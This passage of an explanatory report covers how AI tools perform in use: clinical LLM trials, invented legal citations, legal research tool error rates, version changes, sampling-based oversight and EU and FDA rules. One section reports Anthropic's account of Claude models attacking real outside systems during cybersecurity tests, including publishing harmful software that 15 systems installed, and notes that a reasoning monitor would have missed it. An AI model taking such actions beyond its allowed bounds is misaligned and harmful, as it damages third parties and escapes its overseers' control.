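The on-site physicians' ratings in the Nigerian study are an imperfect standard, because the physicians would have missed 45 of the 49 cases of anaemia under their own plans. In the comparison of plans, an LLM suggestion that correctly departed from the physician's plan would have counted as unhelpful. The study also could not measure recovery, because no patient was treated on the basis of the LLM's advice.

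### The argument about intensive care

Intensive care patients are far sicker, and there is much more data on each of them. In *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness*, Moffett and Weissman (2026) argue that the evidence does not yet justify using foundation models for decisions there. Researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for critical care, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials. Moffett and Weissman accept that a foundation model could perform better and transfer more easily between hospitals, but say that this would not remove the main obstacles to adoption.

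*A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025) presents ICareFM, which outperformed conventional methods and made useful predictions in hospitals and on tasks absent from its training. But a good prediction helps a patient only if it leads to better treatment. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a 2026 review, finds that few researchers have tested LLMs prospectively in intensive care.

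The Kenyan studies support part of the argument. The same model at the same clinics had much less effect on treatment errors before Penda improved the software and began coaching its officers, so accuracy was not the only obstacle. The studies also weaken any general claim that such tools are infeasible, since Penda used one in thousands of ordinary visits and the researchers enrolled their trial's patients in under three months.

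Evidence that the models are safe in primary care does not show that they are safe in intensive care. Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or immediate referral. Clinicians usually have time to correct a wrong suggestion about a cold, but they may not have time to correct a wrong dose of a drug that supports blood pressure. Moffett and Weissman's claim therefore still holds for intensive care, in the sense that evidence is missing, not that the models have failed.

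It should be easier to show an effect on deaths in intensive care, because more patients die. If 20% of patients died within 90 days, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 7,400 patients to detect a 12.7% relative reduction. MetroWest Artificial Intelligence Research Workgroup's *Point-of-Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* registers a trial of ChatGPT-5 in several intensive care units, which had not begun enrolling at the time of the entry. Tundra Space's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* gives the trial's planned size as 1,000 patients and its planned completion date as 2029. With the same 20% death rate, a trial of that size could reliably detect only a fall to about 13% or lower. The trial's main outcome is medical errors, so it may again show better decisions without showing whether more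 patients survive.

### Other countries, clinics and models

Penda is an unusual place to test such a tool. It has had electronic records since 2017, and an earlier system of fixed reminders and other quality work had raised adherence to guidelines from about 40% to over 90%, leaving less room for improvement than at a typical Kenyan clinic. A clinic with more room for improvement may have no electronic records for the tool to read, or nobody to coach its staff, so its results might be closer to those from Penda's first month than to the later ones. Richard Riley, another of the trial's researchers, told the University of Birmingham that the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

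Results can also change with the season. The Nigerian study took place in the dry season, when only 2.6% of the patients assessed for malaria had it. Advice to order fewer malaria tests saved money at little risk then, but the same advice in the rainy season could lead clinicians to miss many more cases.

The Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Agweyu and colleagues expect later versions to do better and describe their result as a benchmark for its time. How much a better model would help depends on what limited the tool. At Penda, most red alerts were already sound and officers fully followed only a fifth of them, so a more accurate model might change little unless officers acted on more of its advice. In Nigeria, a third of the suggested changes moved the plan away from the physician's, which leaves more for a better model to improve. Speed also matters,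 because officers at Penda found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained to the patient. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly because it answered quickly.

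## Incidents and records from systems in use

Court rulings, company investigations and other incident records cover a wider range of systems than a clinical trial, which follows one tool in a few places for a few months. They also include failures that nobody had thought to test for. One well-documented incident proves that a kind of failure can happen, and often shows how. Its frequency can't be estimated from these records, because nobody counts the uses that went well and people rarely report an error that did no visible harm.

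A register of 2,000 failures gives a recorded failure rate of one in 500 if people used the system a million times, or one in 500,000 if they used it a billion times. Either way, the register misses an unknown number of failures. A rising count may mean that the system is getting worse, or that people are using it more or checking it more closely.

### Invented citations in court

The legal records are unusually good because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations and judges publish their rulings. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan punished two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

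A more recent ruling, *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (FindLaw), concerns a woman serving life in prison for murder. A Georgia prosecutor used AI software to draft both her briefs opposing Payne's request for a new trial and the trial judge's order refusing it. Neither the prosecutor nor the judge caught that nine citations in the order were to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The prosecutor admitted that she had not checked the software's citations and identified twelve more bad ones in her trial briefs. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled the order, barred her from appearing before it for six months and told the trial court to write a new order without help from either side.

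Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the fullest public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin mainly includes cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so the database omits fake citations that nobody noticed.

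The number of cases in the database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 from roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools largely explain the fall, and that there are not many cases, all things considered. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, had written that the problem "shows no sign of abating".

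The decline may be smaller than it looks, because Charlotin often learns of cases late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. The current total, minus the 1,390 cases from 2026, is 944, so the count for earlier years has grown by about a third. Similar late additions to the recent quarters could shrink or remove the decline.

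The records are also weak evidence of who makes the most mistakes. Of the 100 entries in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these figures do not establish how the two groups' error rates compare. The collection also includes suspected and disputed cases.

### Error rates of legal research tools

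Legal publishers sell tools that search a database of cases and statutes and give the results to an LLM, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search makes the model less likely to invent a case. But Demir (2026) reports in *Commit or Abstain?* that in 933 of 2,203 tracked matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

The Sixth Circuit described one such failure in *United States v. Farris* (2026). A court-appointed lawyer had a staff member write the first draft of a brief with CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, and then worked on it for six hours. The brief cited real cases but attached quotations that the court could not find anywhere. It also said the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Checking that each case existed would not have caught these errors. The court replaced the lawyer and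 refused to pay him for the appeal.

A ruling like this cannot show how often the tool makes errors, but researchers can measure that by asking it questions with known answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues publicly registered more than 200 questions, then put them to three commercial tools between March and May 2024 (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024; published in a journal in 2025). They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

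| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | About 20% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a legal database. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so Westlaw's had more room for at least one error. The tools did best on the questions that contained a deliberate mistake, such as a false claim about how a judge had voted, so those questions do not explain the high hallucination rates.

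*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested legal research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64%, and the researchers' own tool, STARA, 83%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions.

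The government lawyers who compiled the answer key had missed some laws. Correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%, but the researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools. About 136 of STARA's apparent errors seem to have been laws missing from the key. If Westlaw's tool had found all of those too, its score would rise to about 66%. Westlaw also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut most of the background.

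Error rates like these are hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers make mistakes. Vals AI's *VLAIR* gave 200 research questions to ChatGPT, three legal AI tools and a group of lawyers. All four AI products beat the lawyers on accuracy and scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were missing from the study, so the result does not contradict the low scores of Westlaw and Lexis.

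Demir tested one possible cause of citations to the wrong case. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and several possible descriptions of what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir removed the correct description and made "none of these" the right answer. Six LLMs, mostly small ones on low reasoning settings, still picked a description in 38% to 86% of those questions. A search tool that fails to find the right case could make the same mistake by returning the most similar one.

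AI can help check citations, but it raises many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the bad citations, but the published scores imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were bad, and in a brief with a lower proportion of bad citations, a smaller share of the warnings would be correct.

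### Models that acted on real systems in a supposed simulation

When a model acts by itself, its mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a lawyer can still check a citation before filing it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

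The models in these incidents misjudged their context, and actions that would have been acceptable in a closed exercise caused harm outside it. One model concluded that it was working in a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it recognised that the systems were real. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

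The false instruction does not fully explain what happened. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret it as a sign of a real system. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to believe the targets were simulated. It now considers that claim too strong and attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and recklessness.

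One of Anthropic's safeguards, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. In tests, monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. Anthropic says the incidents would not have occurred if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. The same precaution applies to a hospital testing an AI assistant on practice records, because a connection left open by mistake could let the assistant send real prescriptions.

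Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out some transcripts with internet access. A wider scan of 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. That scan flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate. METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

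### When an update voids the test

Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took these actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so the 30% may not predict their behaviour on real systems.

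A newer version can also be worse at a particular task. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing an invented one at the 1.23% rate and a 49% chance at the 6.57% rate. A law firm that had tested the GPT-4o version and then accepted the updates would have been relying on an outdated error rate.

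A new background instruction, search database or safety filter can change a product's answers even if the model stays the same. The version of ChatGPT Health that researchers tested in January 2026 is no longer available, so nobody can test it alongside the current one. A new test could show how well the current product handles an asthma attack, but if the result were better, outsiders could not tell which change was responsible.

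Organisations that use a model through an API can often choose a dated version that doesn't change. Magesh and colleagues could therefore name the exact version of GPT-4 they tested, but they could identify the legal products only by brand and test date. Developers eventually retire dated versions, so organisations that fix the version will still have to validate a replacement later.

An organisation can keep a private set of its own cases with agreed answers, and run the old and new versions of a model on it before switching. A small set can miss important changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, the organisation would need about 1,100 cases for each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions answer the same cases.

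### From every prescription to a weekly sample

Supervision after release can catch errors that earlier tests missed. The Utah acne pilot that Bruce described began on 5 October 2026, and its AI system chooses from a short list of topical treatments. The physician's review becomes less strict after the 100th patient and again after the 500th, when the physician reviews only a weekly sample.

If the physician finds no errors among the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate is probably below 3% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With no errors among 500, the limit is 0.6%. Both limits assume that the physician recognises every error and that later patients resemble the early ones.

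What the weekly sample can detect depends on its size. The table assumes 20 randomly chosen prescriptions a week.

| Prescriptions with an error | Chance that one week's sample includes an error | Weeks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 3 |
| 1% | 18% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 150 |

A sample of this size would soon reveal a common fault, such as one that appeared after an update, but it could miss a rare and dangerous one for years. The review also comes too late for the affected patients, because the physician sees the prescription after the system has issued it.

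In Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. With 10% sampling, the first error a reviewer sees is on average the tenth the system has made, whatever the error rate. Reviewing every renewal of the riskiest drugs and sampling the rest would catch more of the serious errors for the same amount of work.

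A physician who reads the same answers as the AI system can also miss errors caused by something the patient left out. Finding such errors requires contacting some of the patients or tracking their outcomes.

### Legal requirements

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The Act sets no minimum score, but providers must state in the instructions for use the accuracy level and how they measured it. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by their surroundings or users. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must repeat the compliance assessment.

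High-risk uses include screening job applicants, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, helping judges research the law and prioritising emergency patients. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its provider's stated purpose. A general-purpose chatbot may therefore not count as high-risk, even if people use it to decide whether to go to hospital.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

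The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. It revised its guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, must support or advise health professionals, and must let them review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on it.

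The exemption covers only tools for professionals. Software that gives such advice directly to patients generally remains a regulated device (DocNotes, 2026). The new guidance is more lenient towards tools that give a single recommendation and adds examples that may affect LLMs that summarise records, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

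The condition about independent review is the hardest for an LLM to meet. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* advises companies with LLM products to consider whether the training data are accessible enough for a professional to complete that review. Most developers keep these data secret. A tool can show the guideline behind each suggestion, but this helps only if the doctor checks it. In the experiments with planted errors, many physicians accepted ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses even though they were free to reject them.
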